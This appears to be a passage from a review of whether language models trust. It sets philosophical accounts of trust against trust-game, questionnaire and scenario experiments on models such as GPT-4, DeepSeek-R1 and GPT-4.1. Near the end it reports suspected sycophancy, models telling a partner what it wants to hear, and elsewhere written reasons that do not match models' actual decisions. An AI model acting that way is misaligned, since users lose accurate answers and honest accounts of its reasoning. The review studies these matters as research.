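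Philosophers and scientists do not agree that AI systems really have the qualities implied by the phrase "trustworthy AI". Defenders of the phrase might instead say that it matches how the public thinks, but Deroy finds the evidence for this mixed. People apply gender stereotypes to robots and hold them partly accountable for mistakes, but they also return fewer favours to an AI than to a human stranger. She suggests that many people hold half-understood beliefs about AI, similar to beliefs about ghosts. Someone can believe that the dead watch the living, that watching requires eyes and that the dead have no eyes, without ever considering the three beliefs together. Similarly, people say that a driverless car "made a mistake" while agreeing that mistakes require intentions and that cars have none. Official talk of trustworthy machines may strengthen such beliefs.

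Deroy is most open to the defence based on law. Courts already treat corporations as persons with duties, so a legal text might call an AI trustworthy by analogy. She would allow this if the text stated the analogy openly and the benefits outweighed the risks.

Deroy's conclusion concerns the official statements of public institutions, which she holds to a higher standard than companies or journalists. It also does not apply directly to models as the ones doing the trusting. Selfish people trust others, so trusting does not require benevolence, even if deserving trust may. One can therefore agree with Deroy about "trustworthy AI" and still think it an open question whether a model trusts anyone.

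### The case for careful use

Defenders of psychological terms start from what trust does:

1. A state counts as trust because of what causes it and what it leads to.
2. Something other than a human brain could have a state with these causes and effects.
3. Experiments can show whether a particular network has such a state.
4. Researchers may therefore say that a network trusts, in this functional sense, if experiments support it, and they should not rule it out just because it is a network.

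One route to this position is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. One can apply physics, reason from the system's design, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. Most people who play against a chess computer use the third method. Without knowing anything about its circuits, they assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

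On this approach, "the model trusts Anna" is justified if it predicts more than a simpler description would. If a model sends half of its money to everyone, "it sends half" predicts its behaviour as well as "it trusts them" does. But suppose that after seeing Anna keep a difficult promise, the model accepts her side of a dispute, recommends a larger loan to her and checks her work less often. "The model trusts Anna" then predicts all three behaviours.

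Critics object that this standard is too easy to meet, since even a thermostat would count as "wanting" the room at 20 degrees and "believing" that it is colder. Dennett accepted that thermostats qualify in a minimal way. But he was not enthusiastic about humanlike machines, and Deroy cites him among those who regard AI systems as inanimate tools. The two views are compatible, because one can predict a tool's behavior by treating it as an agent without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

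Functionalism is a more demanding theory, because it also concerns what happens inside a system and so excludes systems that only look right from outside. It defines a mental state by its causes, effects and connections to other states, whatever it is made of. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a system that does sums by looking up memorised answers. It is not competent at addition because it cannot handle new cases, whereas a network that has learned a general method is competent even if no human adds that way. By the same reasoning, a model that had only memorised published trust games would not have a functional state of trust, but one that applied what it had learned about a partner to unfamiliar kinds of dependence might.

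Functionalism's main weakness here is that it leaves open which causes and effects define trust. If the list of them is too short, a bank's credit-scoring formula would count as trusting the bank's customers. If the list includes resentment after a betrayal, a model may need something close to emotion to count as trusting. Two researchers could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether the model trusts. They can limit this problem by writing down the list before running the experiments.

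### Over-denial

Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite of anthropomorphism "anthropocentric bias". People show it when they hold a model to human standards without good reason, or refuse to recognise a capacity because it differs from the human version.

One form is to conclude from a failed test that the model lacks the capacity. Psychologists know that a nervous student can fail an exam on material she understands, but researchers seldom make the same allowance for models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case from grammar in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models both by asking which of two sentences was better and by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them. The second method often gave better results. Answering the question required an additional skill, and the lack of that skill had hidden what the models knew about grammar. In another case, people seemed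 to outperform models on nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they matched or outperformed people.

Similar problems could affect the trust game. A model that sends nothing may be unwilling to depend on its partner, but it may also have overlooked that the experimenter triples the money. Or it may have had no room to work through the problem before answering, a restriction that Millière and Rathkopf show can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. They also report that a network can learn a general method for a task while memorised answers continue to interfere with it. A model that has read hundreds of descriptions of the trust game might give the textbook answer regardless of what it has inferred about its partner.

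The other form of the bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a capacity because the model achieves it by non-human means. If trust were defined partly by activity in the insula and the release of dopamine, for example, no computer could trust anyone. Millière and Rathkopf object that this turns an empirical question into a matter of definition. They recommend describing capacities at the level of the algorithm, without reference to the material that runs it. If they are right, a neural network that differed from Krueger and Meyer-Lindenberg's four-network model would fail to support the mechanistic claim, but the functional claim could still be true.

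The comparison with addition is limited, because an unfamiliar method of adding can be checked against the right answer, but there is no correct amount to send to a stranger. Trust can be held to a standard only where one can check whether the partner deserved it. A model could meet that standard by estimating the odds well, which many philosophers would call reliance rather than trust. The argument against over-denial is therefore more convincing for the ability to judge trustworthiness than for trust itself.

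Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when the feature contributes little to what the network does. They say this encourages anthropomorphism, and they do not recommend resolving every doubt in a model's favor.

### Trust within a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest a compromise in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). If people think of a chatbot as playing a character, they can use everyday psychological words without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains the idea with Google's LaMDA, a chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed to be sentient. "LaMDA is in pain" is acceptable if it is short for "within the LaMDA fiction, LaMDA is in pain". Likewise, "the model trusts the user" would mean that the assistant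 character trusts the user. A footnote in Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes the role-play framing as a way to use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

Shanahan and colleagues also offer a subtler version, in which the model maintains many possible characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. Early in a conversation about a loan, both a trusting lender and a suspicious one may fit the text. A researcher who runs the model twice from the same point may get one the first time and the other the second. Until the text rules one out, the question of whether "the model" trusts the applicant may have no answer.

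A simple check is to repeat the same conversation many times and under different assigned characters. If the apparent trust changes with the character, treating it as a stable trait of the model is a mistake. The functional claim could still be true of each character, because to play a trusting lender consistently, the network has to keep track of whom the lender trusts and let this affect the loan. Even though the lender is fictional, a bank that follows its recommendation pays out real money.

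### What full-sense trust requires

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo has proposed an account of trust that even simple software can satisfy. *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) considers programs that pursue goals but have no mental states or feelings, such as a buyer and a seller in an automated market. The buyer calculates the share of the seller's relevant actions that succeeded, including those involving other buyers, and compares it with a threshold. If a seller has delivered 95 of 100 orders and the threshold is 0.9, the buyer purchases from it without supervising it. The threshold has to be high enough that delegating is better for the buyer than doing the job itself.

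For Taddeo, trust is a property of the purchase, which takes less effort than it otherwise would. She measures the level of trust, *y*, from the share of its resources, *x*, that the trustor spends on supervising or replacing the other party:

y = (1 − 2x)³

A trustor that spends none of its resources has a trust level of 1. Spending a quarter of them gives 0.125, spending half gives 0, and spending all of them gives −1, which is complete distrust. The exponent can change to account for the context.

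The formula would give the highest trust score to a program that never checks anyone because it has no means of checking. Taddeo's definition excludes such a program because it requires the trustor to choose the trustee based on the trustee's record. This requirement has the odd consequence that two programs without records interact without trust at first, as Taddeo says Robinson Crusoe and Friday did. Sending money to an anonymous stranger in the original trust game would not show trust either. To cover human cases, such as a gullible customer who picks a bank at random, Taddeo broadens the definition so that the trustor only has to consider the trustee trustworthy. Many philosophers would object that both versions describe reliance, not trust.

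What they find missing is usually one of three things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a minimal kind of vulnerability, in which the trustor risks only that the other party will not do what the trustor depends on them to do. Taddeo's buyer meets this condition because its order may never arrive. Mayer and colleagues require the loss to be important to the trustor. A model that plays a trust game with an imaginary $10 cannot spend the money and ends the game no poorer, whatever its partner does. The game cannot show whether the model has interests, meaning whether anything can go well or badly for it. However, an experimenter can test part of vulnerability by observing whether a model gives up checks it could have made, because beyond some point, the more people monitor others, the less they trust them.

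For Baier, people who trust expect goodwill from the other person and are vulnerable to its limits, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough, if the trustee wants to maintain the relationship and so takes the trustor's interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats women well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not consider him trustworthy if they knew his reasons.

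A network could plausibly represent an expectation about motives. To test this, an experimenter could show a model one partner who repays under threat of a fine and another who repays out of concern, then remove the fine and see whether the model treats them differently. Whether trust also requires a feeling depends on what kind of attitude it is. Zac Cogley argues that trust is a belief that the other person owes us goodwill, not an emotional attitude such as hope. On this view, a model would not need feelings to trust, but it would need beliefs, and whether models have beliefs is also disputed. Perhaps nobody owes goodwill to a model. Its belief would then be false, but people can also trust someone who they wrongly think owes them goodwill.

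A person can be betrayed without feeling betrayed. A man whose friend secretly sells his confidences has been betrayed even if he never finds out. But perhaps only beings that could feel betrayed are open to betrayal at all. There may be exceptions even to this condition. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, expecting some misuse but hoping that being trusted will make the child more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such parents would arguably be disappointed, not betrayed. A defender of the condition can reply that these parents are still capable of being betrayed, which nobody has established for a model. A model's statement that it feels betrayed is weak evidence, because its training text contains many such statements by people.

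The full-sense claim therefore comes cheaply on Taddeo's account. On accounts that require interests or openness to betrayal, it remains unsupported.

### What the functional claim survives

A functional claim about a model does not imply that the model has money, interests or feelings, so showing that it lacks them does not refute the claim. The arguments about glosslighting and "trustworthy AI" don't refute it either, because they concern how people should describe a finding. A researcher can answer those arguments by writing "a state that works like trust in these respects" and naming the respects. Shevlin and Halina ask for better evidence, and Floridi and Nobre's point applies mainly to comparisons with the brain.

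Experiments could refute it, for example by showing that the model follows a separate rule in each task, with no common state behind the rules.

Someone who agrees with Baier can accept all the evidence for the functional state and still call it functional reliance rather than trust. Trust would differ from reliance in how it responds to motives. If a model became equally cautious after an honest mistake and after a lie that caused the same loss, reliance would describe its behaviour well enough. A stronger reaction to the lie would suggest something closer to trust, but not conclusively, because a liar is more likely to cause further losses, and a system that only estimated risk would also treat the two cases differently. The experimenter would have to make future losses equally likely in both cases and see whether the difference remained.

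## Trust games played by language models

Most behavioural evidence that language models trust others comes from the trust game. A researcher puts the rules in a prompt, asks the model how much money it would send the other player, and compares the answer with what people sent. This is cheap and quick, and researchers have done it with dozens of models.

### The first large study

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. They placed each persona before the game's instructions, so that a model answered once as each character, such as a lawyer or an analyst. The prompt gave the model an imaginary $10 and an anonymous partner. The models were GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families.

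Nearly all of them sent something. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, compared with about $6 for people. Xie and colleagues concluded that language models generally exhibit trust in this game, and that GPT-4's trust closely resembles human trust. They based the second conclusion mainly on comparisons involving reciprocity, risk and what they call prosocial preference.

To test for reciprocity, the researchers compared the trust game with the dictator game, in which the recipient can't return any money. GPT-4 gave $6.30 in the dictator game and $0.60 more in the trust game. People also gave more in the trust game, but the difference was $2.40. By the economists' method of subtracting the dictator-game amount from the trust-game amount, generosity could account for about nine tenths of what GPT-4 sent in the trust game. An earlier draft of the paper, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human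 Trust Behaviors?*, gives the averages for every model.

| Player | Dictator game | Trust game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $3.60 | $6.00 | +$2.40 |
| GPT-4 | $6.30 | $6.90 | +$0.60 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | $3.70 | $4.10 | +$0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | $5.10 | $5.30 | +$0.20 |
| Vicuna 33B | $4.10 | $4.20 | +$0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $0 |
| Vicuna 7B | $7.40 | $7.40 | $0 |
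| Vicuna 13B | $6.40 | $6.20 | −$0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | $5.80 | $5.40 | −$0.40 |
| text-davinci-003 | $6.50 | $5.90 | −$0.60 |

The differences average almost exactly zero across the nine models. GPT-4 has the largest difference in one direction, and text-davinci-003 has an equally large one in the other. GPT-4's result was only just significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed). It may reflect a real expectation of reciprocity in the most capable model, but it could also be the largest of nine chance differences.

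The risk comparison used a game that stated the probability that the partner would cooperate. Refusing to trust paid $10 for certain, while trusting paid $15 if the partner cooperated and $8 otherwise. GPT-4 trusted more often as the probability rose, much as people do, but Vicuna 13B did not. However, anyone who cared only about money would also start trusting once the probability passed 2/7, or about 29%. The comparison shows that GPT-4 uses the stated odds, as it would in a lottery.

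The test of prosocial preference gives the strongest result. With a 46% chance of a good outcome, 72% of the GPT-4 personas took the risk when it depended on a person, and only 21% took an equivalent gamble. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment with people, the figures were 54% and 29%. The odds were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain why GPT-4 took the risk more often when it depended on a person. GPT-4 may favor options that mention trusting someone, or it may have memorized that experiment. Unlike people, the other eight models took even the plain gamble in 68% to 94% of cases.

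Xie and colleagues also ran 16 repeated games between pairs of GPT-4 personas. They looked for three patterns found in human games: the partner returns more than the first player sent, the share returned stays stable, and the amounts do not fluctuate widely. Each pattern appeared in at least 14 of the 16 games, compared with 7 to 10 for GPT-3.5. A partner who always returned half of the tripled money would produce the first two patterns without any trust on either side.

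### Written reasons as evidence

To test whether a model was just sending positive amounts at random, Xie and colleagues asked each persona to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum, then checked whether the sum made sense given these. One persona wrote about the goodness of humanity and gave $10. Another wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and gave $5.

These reasons are good evidence that the amounts were not random, but weak evidence about what produced them. The persona may have produced both the reasons and the amounts. A description of a warm-hearted person makes warm reasons and a large sum likely, even if the reasons have no influence on the sum. Models also learn from a lot of text in which people justify their choices, so they can write a sensible justification for almost any amount. Long and Teplica make a related criticism of this study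 in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), citing research in which models' explanations predicted their behaviour poorly and their written reasoning did not match their final decisions.

An experimenter could test the reasons directly by giving a cautious persona the generous persona's reasons as its own. If it then sent more, the reasons would have some influence. Another test is to ask for a model's beliefs beforehand and see whether it acts on them. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, did this with two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2. They asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust, and then had it play the trust game as 50 different personas.

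The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's predicted order of groups matches the order in its play and −1 if the two are reversed. When the question included the game's rules, the median correlation across traits was between 0.4 and 0.5 for all three models. In every model, the correlation was 1 for openness but negative for education, so the education groups that a model had described as more trusting tended to send less. Some traits had only two or three levels, which makes individual correlations crude. Consistency tended to get worse when the researchers instructed a model to adopt a different belief. Models also predicted their own moves less accurately in later rounds. A model's statement about whom it trusts is therefore not a substitute for observing what it does.

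### Responses to partners and goals

Trust should depend on how the other party behaves. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it did in ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The researchers used the public websites between November 2023 and January 2024 and did not assign detailed personas. The first player had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to the second. Some games lasted one round, some lasted six, and in others a die roll could end the game early. The researchers collected 600 to 700 single-round games and 330 to 500 longer ones for each combination of chatbot and instructions, and compared them with games played by 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment.

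In the single-round game, the chatbots sent about as much as people did. They differed more from people in how much they returned and in how they played over several rounds. Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed the results more than switching to another chatbot or another version of the game. The chatbots' responses to a partner's moves and to changes in the rules looked random, although ChatGPT-4's responses improved somewhat when it was told to be selfish or unselfish.

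Part of this instability may come from the method. Each request had the chatbot play both sides of a batch of games, 30 for the single-round game and five for the longer ones, so the games within a batch were not independent of one another. The study does show that personas matter a great deal, since ChatGPT-4 sent much less with neutral instructions than the median of 70% it had sent as one of the 53 characters.

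In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) paired each model with an entirely predictable program that returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money in each of ten rounds. In every round the model received a new $10 and learned how many rounds remained and how much the program had returned on average. The prompt also told the model to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. The researchers scored each model by its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned.

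With the profit goal, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33 against the three partners. A player who never sent anything would have had the same scores, finishing with $100 each time when the best possible totals were $100, $150 and $300. OpenAI's o3-mini did almost the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.75, because it sent money early to find out what the partner would do and then adjusted.

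With the risk-seeking goal, o3-mini scored 0, 1 and 1, meaning it sent everything in every round, even to a partner that never returned anything. With the helpful goal, it scored above 0.9 against all three partners. It could therefore adapt to its partner, but whether it did depended on a word or two in the prompt, so a trust score for o3-mini would mean very little without the goal.

Li and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 shows early signs of theory of mind. But its partner had no mind to reason about, and a model that only learned the average payout would have played the same way. The results would support a claim about trust only if the model played differently when the prompt attributed the same payouts to a machine.

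Another proposal, from Teo (2026) in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, is that models barely learn within a game. It uses a theory that sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who does not think about the others picks 50 on average. One who expects this picks 33, one who expects 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0. People average about 37 on their first try.

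Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family in six sizes and 360 combinations of settings. A model's size determined its depth of reasoning, which then stayed fixed. In a ten-round game where four players contribute to a common pool, people contribute less over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not stop contributing in an announced final round, when cooperation can no longer bring later benefits. Teo concludes that models retrieve a response suited to the general type of game rather than working out the particular game.

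A player of this kind could make a humanlike first move in a trust game but would not lose trust after a betrayal. However, the finding comes from one older family of models, and neither of Teo's games measures trust. DeepSeek-R1 did adjust to its partner. Qwen3, a later generation of the family Teo tested, stopped contributing in the final round of a similar pool game run by Long and Teplica.

### Eliciting a model's expectation of trustworthiness

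The amount that a player sends combines several things, including generosity and an expectation about the partner. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to isolate the expectation. They wanted each model's prior, meaning what it expects of second players in general before it has any evidence about them. Their method feeds a model's answers back to it:

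1. Choose a starting rate of return, such as 80%.
2. Generate five imaginary games at that rate. The first players send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the second players receive $75 in total. Each of these dollars has an 80% chance of going back.
3. Show the model the five results and ask what fraction the next second player will return.
4. Use the answer as the new rate and go back to step 2.

Each answer is a compromise between the five games and what the model expected anyway. The next five games depend only on that answer, so the starting rate gradually loses its influence, while the model's expectation affects every step. Yan and colleagues describe the prior with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It works as if the model had already seen α dollars returned and β dollars kept. If R of the 75 dollars go back, the updated estimate is

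(α + R) ÷ (α + β + 75)

Suppose α is 6 and β is 10, so the prior mean is a return of 37.5%. At a starting rate of 80%, about 60 of the 75 dollars go back, and the model's answer is 66/91, or 72.5%. The next five games use that rate, and the following answer is about 66.4%. Each step removes about 18% of the remaining distance to 37.5%, so the average answer after 20 steps is 38.4%. A real chain keeps fluctuating because whether each dollar goes back is random. Yan and colleagues treat the spread of its later answers as an estimate of the whole prior.

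They ran 270 chains of 30 steps for each of 20 models, starting from nine rates between 10% and 90%. The chains usually settled within 20 steps. They show the prior's average more reliably than its spread, because a chain reproduces the full prior only if each answer is a random draw from the model's updated belief. If each answer is instead the average of that belief, the centre stays the same but the spread shrinks. In the example above, the variance falls to about half.

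GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which has a mean of 37%. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns, and a few models' distributions had two peaks. The human distribution came from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, in which each data point is the average of a whole experiment. Individuals vary much more than these averages, and in the original experiment many were at one extreme or the other. The score may therefore understate how closely a model with two peaks matches individual people.

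To check that the prior affects behaviour, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play as the second player after seeing one earlier game. GPT-4.1's own prior predicted its play slightly better than the human prior did (errors of 0.119 and 0.127), and both did better than a prior that treated every rate as equally likely (0.161).

An expectation is only one part of trust. The experimenter triples the money sent, so the first player breaks even when the partner returns a third of the tripled amount. A first player who cared only about average earnings would send all $10 if they expected 37% back, and nothing if they expected 30%. The chains do not show how much a model would send, or whether it would act on its expectation at all.

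In a second experiment, the prompt described the first player as a particular kind of person or as a public figure, and GPT-4.1 predicted how much this player would get back. The averages ranged from 30% to 45%. Yan and colleagues explained the variation with two dimensions from research on stereotypes, warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability). They invented four first players who were high or low on each:

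| First player | Predicted return |
|---|---|
| Cold and incompetent | 18.4% |
| Cold and competent | 20.1% |
| Warm and incompetent | 34.5% |
| Warm and competent | 44.8% |

Warmth mattered far more than competence, which helped mainly when the player was also warm. GPT-4.1 then rated the other characters on both dimensions from 0 to 1. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, for a predicted return of about 30%. Gandhi received 0.95 and 0.90, for a predicted return of about 43%. Such predictions explained 81% of the variation between characters.

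GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the returns, so the 81% shows that its stereotypes are consistent with one another, but not that people would repay Musk less than Gandhi. The result also concerns how the model expects others to treat these characters rather than how much it would trust them itself. Competence matters little, which is unsurprising because nothing in the game depends on the first player's skill.

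### Memorised experiments

A model that sends $5 in a trust game may be repeating the published average, since its training data probably includes much of the literature on the game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to a study of how groups of models form conventions. It argues that real social behaviour and the repetition of known findings would produce the same output, so researchers cannot tell from the output which one occurred.

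Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the theoretical solution to a famous game, while people depart from it because they have limited time and attention. This does not fit the trust game well, because the theoretical solution is to send nothing and most models send a good deal. Only o1-mini and o3-mini with a profit goal came close to the theory. Training data contain both the theory and the human averages, and a prompt may steer a model towards either one.

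The best control is to change the payoffs so that the memorised answer is no longer a good one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people reject very low offers. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one of 12 open models set its threshold correctly, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Researchers could test the trust game in a similar way by telling the model that the experimenter halves the money it sends. A model that still sent $5 would be either repeating the memorised answer or giving money away.

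Researchers can also disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the usual payoffs and choices so that the model is less likely to recognise the experiment. Researchers can check whether the disguise works by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to name the game.

### Wording and variation

People are sensitive to how a game is described, but models can be extremely sensitive to it. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule to a model's choices under some wordings and tested how well it worked under another. A score of 0 means the rule works as well as one fitted to the new wording, and 1 is the worst possible result. The average score was 0.052 for a choice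 between lotteries and 0.525 for each of the trust and dictator games, the worst of the seven.

Trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's choices. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the units of the payoffs shifted cooperation by up to 64 points, in different directions for different models. Researchers can control for this by running many wordings and reporting the range of results. This is especially important when subtracting dictator-game results from trust-game results, because a gap of $0.60 could easily come from an incidental difference between the prompts.

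A model's answers can also vary too little. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the larger Llama 2 models sent nearly the same amount whatever the persona. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, spreads the answers out, but Teo found that it does not reproduce the mix of player types found among people. Significance tests that treat each run or persona as a separate person can make a quirk of one model look like a general fact. It is better to compare the full distribution of amounts with the human distribution, and to treat each model, rather than each run, as one observation when making claims about models in general.

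Results for the newest commercial models are scarce, and not every game called a "trust game" is one. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term for a repeated game between Gemini and DeepSeek in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has to commit first, as one does in a trust game. The published record contains ten matches under identical rules. Both models cooperated in every round of five matches, and in most of the others cooperation soon broke down. A single match could therefore have suggested either that the models trust each other or that they don't.

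### Missing stakes

Trust requires risk, and a game played for imaginary dollars involves none. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022) describes an attempt to add real stakes. The experimenter told text-davinci-003 that he would buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells its services, if the model wrote "B". If it wrote "A", he would buy anywhere from none to three times as many. He paid with his own money. The experiment compared this game with a hypothetical version and with one in which the model made an individual decision without depending on anyone. According to Ou and colleagues, the real incentives affected the model's trusting behaviour.

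The money went to OpenAI, however, and nothing suggests that the model was better off. A model's reply depends only on the text it receives, so a false promise to buy tokens would have had the same effect as a true one in the same words. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to a description of real stakes. A stronger control would give the model a task that its partner could cause it to fail, such as a software project with a fixed budget, and let it choose between spending part of the budget to check the partner's work and relying on it. The model's choice could then harm the task, but this would not establish that the model itself has something to lose.

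### Giving mistaken for trust

Developers train assistants to be helpful, and an assistant that gives money away freely will score high in the trust game without expecting anything in return. The dictator game is the basic control, if the two prompts are otherwise identical. A second control is to ask the model how much it expects back and check whether it sends more when it expects more, as people do. A third uses a random device to decide how much is returned, as in the oxytocin experiments, but lets the partner keep the rest, so the model can still be generous. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used all three controls on models they had retrained, and found that some models that expected nearly the same return sent very different amounts.

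## Questionnaires and written scenarios given to models

Besides playing games with models, researchers give them questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans, or describe people to them and ask for a rating or a decision. These methods can test parts of trust that a money game barely measures, such as how a trustor judges someone's integrity. However, a model's answers may be only weakly related to what it does elsewhere.

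### Trust in people described as competent, kind or honest

Lerman and Dover tested whether the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness also affect how much language models trust someone. They described people whose competence (their word for ability), benevolence and integrity were each high or low, giving eight combinations, and also varied age, religion and gender. Five models responded to these descriptions in five scenarios, including one about a manager and one about a loan, for a total of 43,200 simulations. They compared the models' responses with those of human participants.

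The design varies the three qualities independently, so a researcher can separate their effects on trust. This is harder in everyday life, where competent colleagues may also tend to be honest. To measure the effect of competence, the researcher can take the average answer for the four combinations with high competence and subtract the average for the four with low competence.

In the manager scenario, each of the three qualities changed the models' ratings more than twice as much as people's. The differences were 3.58, 3.29 and 3.22 rating points in the models, compared with 1.57, 1.49 and 1.28 in people. The three qualities also explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. The models showed a weaker halo effect, which is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality improve one's judgement of the others. For example, someone who reads that a manager is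 kind may start to think she is more competent too.

This pattern held in most cases, but the five models differed in how they reached their answers about trust. The three qualities predicted those answers poorly for some combinations of model and scenario.

Where the pattern did hold, the models fitted the theory of Mayer and colleagues better than people did. That may count against the claim that the models trust as people do, because the theory is a simplified account of people, who also remember past managers, form overall impressions and differ in how readily they trust anyone. Simply adding up scores for the three qualities would fit the theory perfectly. If the three qualities explained 40% of the variation in people's answers, a model in which they explained 45% would be more humanlike than one in which they explained 90%. The models' training data probably also included a good deal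 about the theory, and a description that covers all three qualities may prompt them to apply it.

Some of the gap could come from the human data. People differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, which lowers the explained variation without changing the average differences. The average differences are harder to attribute to the human data. For inattention alone to produce the human figures, between 55% and 60% of participants would have had to ignore the description while the rest responded exactly as the models did. That seems too many, although people may also avoid the ends of a rating scale. Dover similarly says in Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* that models can reproduce aspects of human reasoning consistently, but that we should not assume they see people as we do.

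The functional claim requires signs of competence and honesty to raise a model's trust, though not necessarily by the same amount as a person's. In most of these scenarios, they did. But the descriptions told the models which qualities each person had. A harder test would give a model someone's work history and messages and have it infer those qualities.

Age, religion and gender also affected the models' trust in some cases, especially in the financial scenarios. People have such biases too, so finding them in a model does not make it less humanlike, but they are evidence of likeness only if they favour the same groups in the same situations. These biases may also make loan decisions a poor measure of trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. That would be the case if changing an applicant's religion changed the loan but not the model's rating of the applicant's honesty and competence.

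### Trust between two copies of a model

A scenario usually gives only one measure of trust. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) used three and checked whether they agreed. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and in each conversation the trustor and the trustee were copies of the same model.

The researchers tried to build trust in several ways. In one, the trustee made friendly small talk for three turns, sometimes with instructions to be funny, pay compliments or show empathy. In another, the researchers inserted a ready-made conversation, such as one between gaming partners or a therapist and client. They also gave some trustors standing instructions that described the other model as a trusted confidant or long-time collaborator, sometimes followed by small talk.

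They then measured trust with an 18-item questionnaire based on a scale by John Rempel and colleagues, which psychologists use for couples and other close relationships. It has six items on dependability, six on faith and six on predictability. The trustor read them as questions from the trustee, such as whether it felt secure facing new situations because the trustee would never let it down. Small talk greatly raised GPT-4o's scores for faith. Gemini's scores rose for faith and predictability, and DeepSeek's barely changed. Dependability scores did not rise significantly for any of the three models.

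If the questionnaire measures trust, it is strange for a model to report high faith in a stranger after three friendly messages. Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The trustee itself asked the questions, so agreeing was also polite.

The wording is also a problem, because half of the items are negative and turning them into questions made some of them contradictory. One item covers both whether the trustee's behaviour is variable and whether the trustor can always be sure what will come next. A trusting model should answer no to the first and yes to the second, but it can give only one number. A model that always gave the same number would score exactly 50% on each group of six items, and several of the scores without any trust-building were exactly 50%.

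The second measure consisted of 36 investment prompts, with each of 12 games presented at budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Before any trust-building, Gemini was more cautious at higher stakes, investing 58% of the smallest budget but only 33% of the largest. Trust-building raised investment mainly in Gemini. It had little effect on GPT-4o, and at higher stakes it made DeepSeek invest less. The 12 games include a plain request for money and an offer to divide a sum, and the trustor can get nothing back from either. Part of the score therefore reflects generosity rather than trust, which is also a problem with the trust game.

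For the third measure, the trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer, and the researchers recorded how often the trustor changed its answer. They used 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. The trustee's argument on a given question was identical every time, but every way of building trust still made the trustor easier to persuade.

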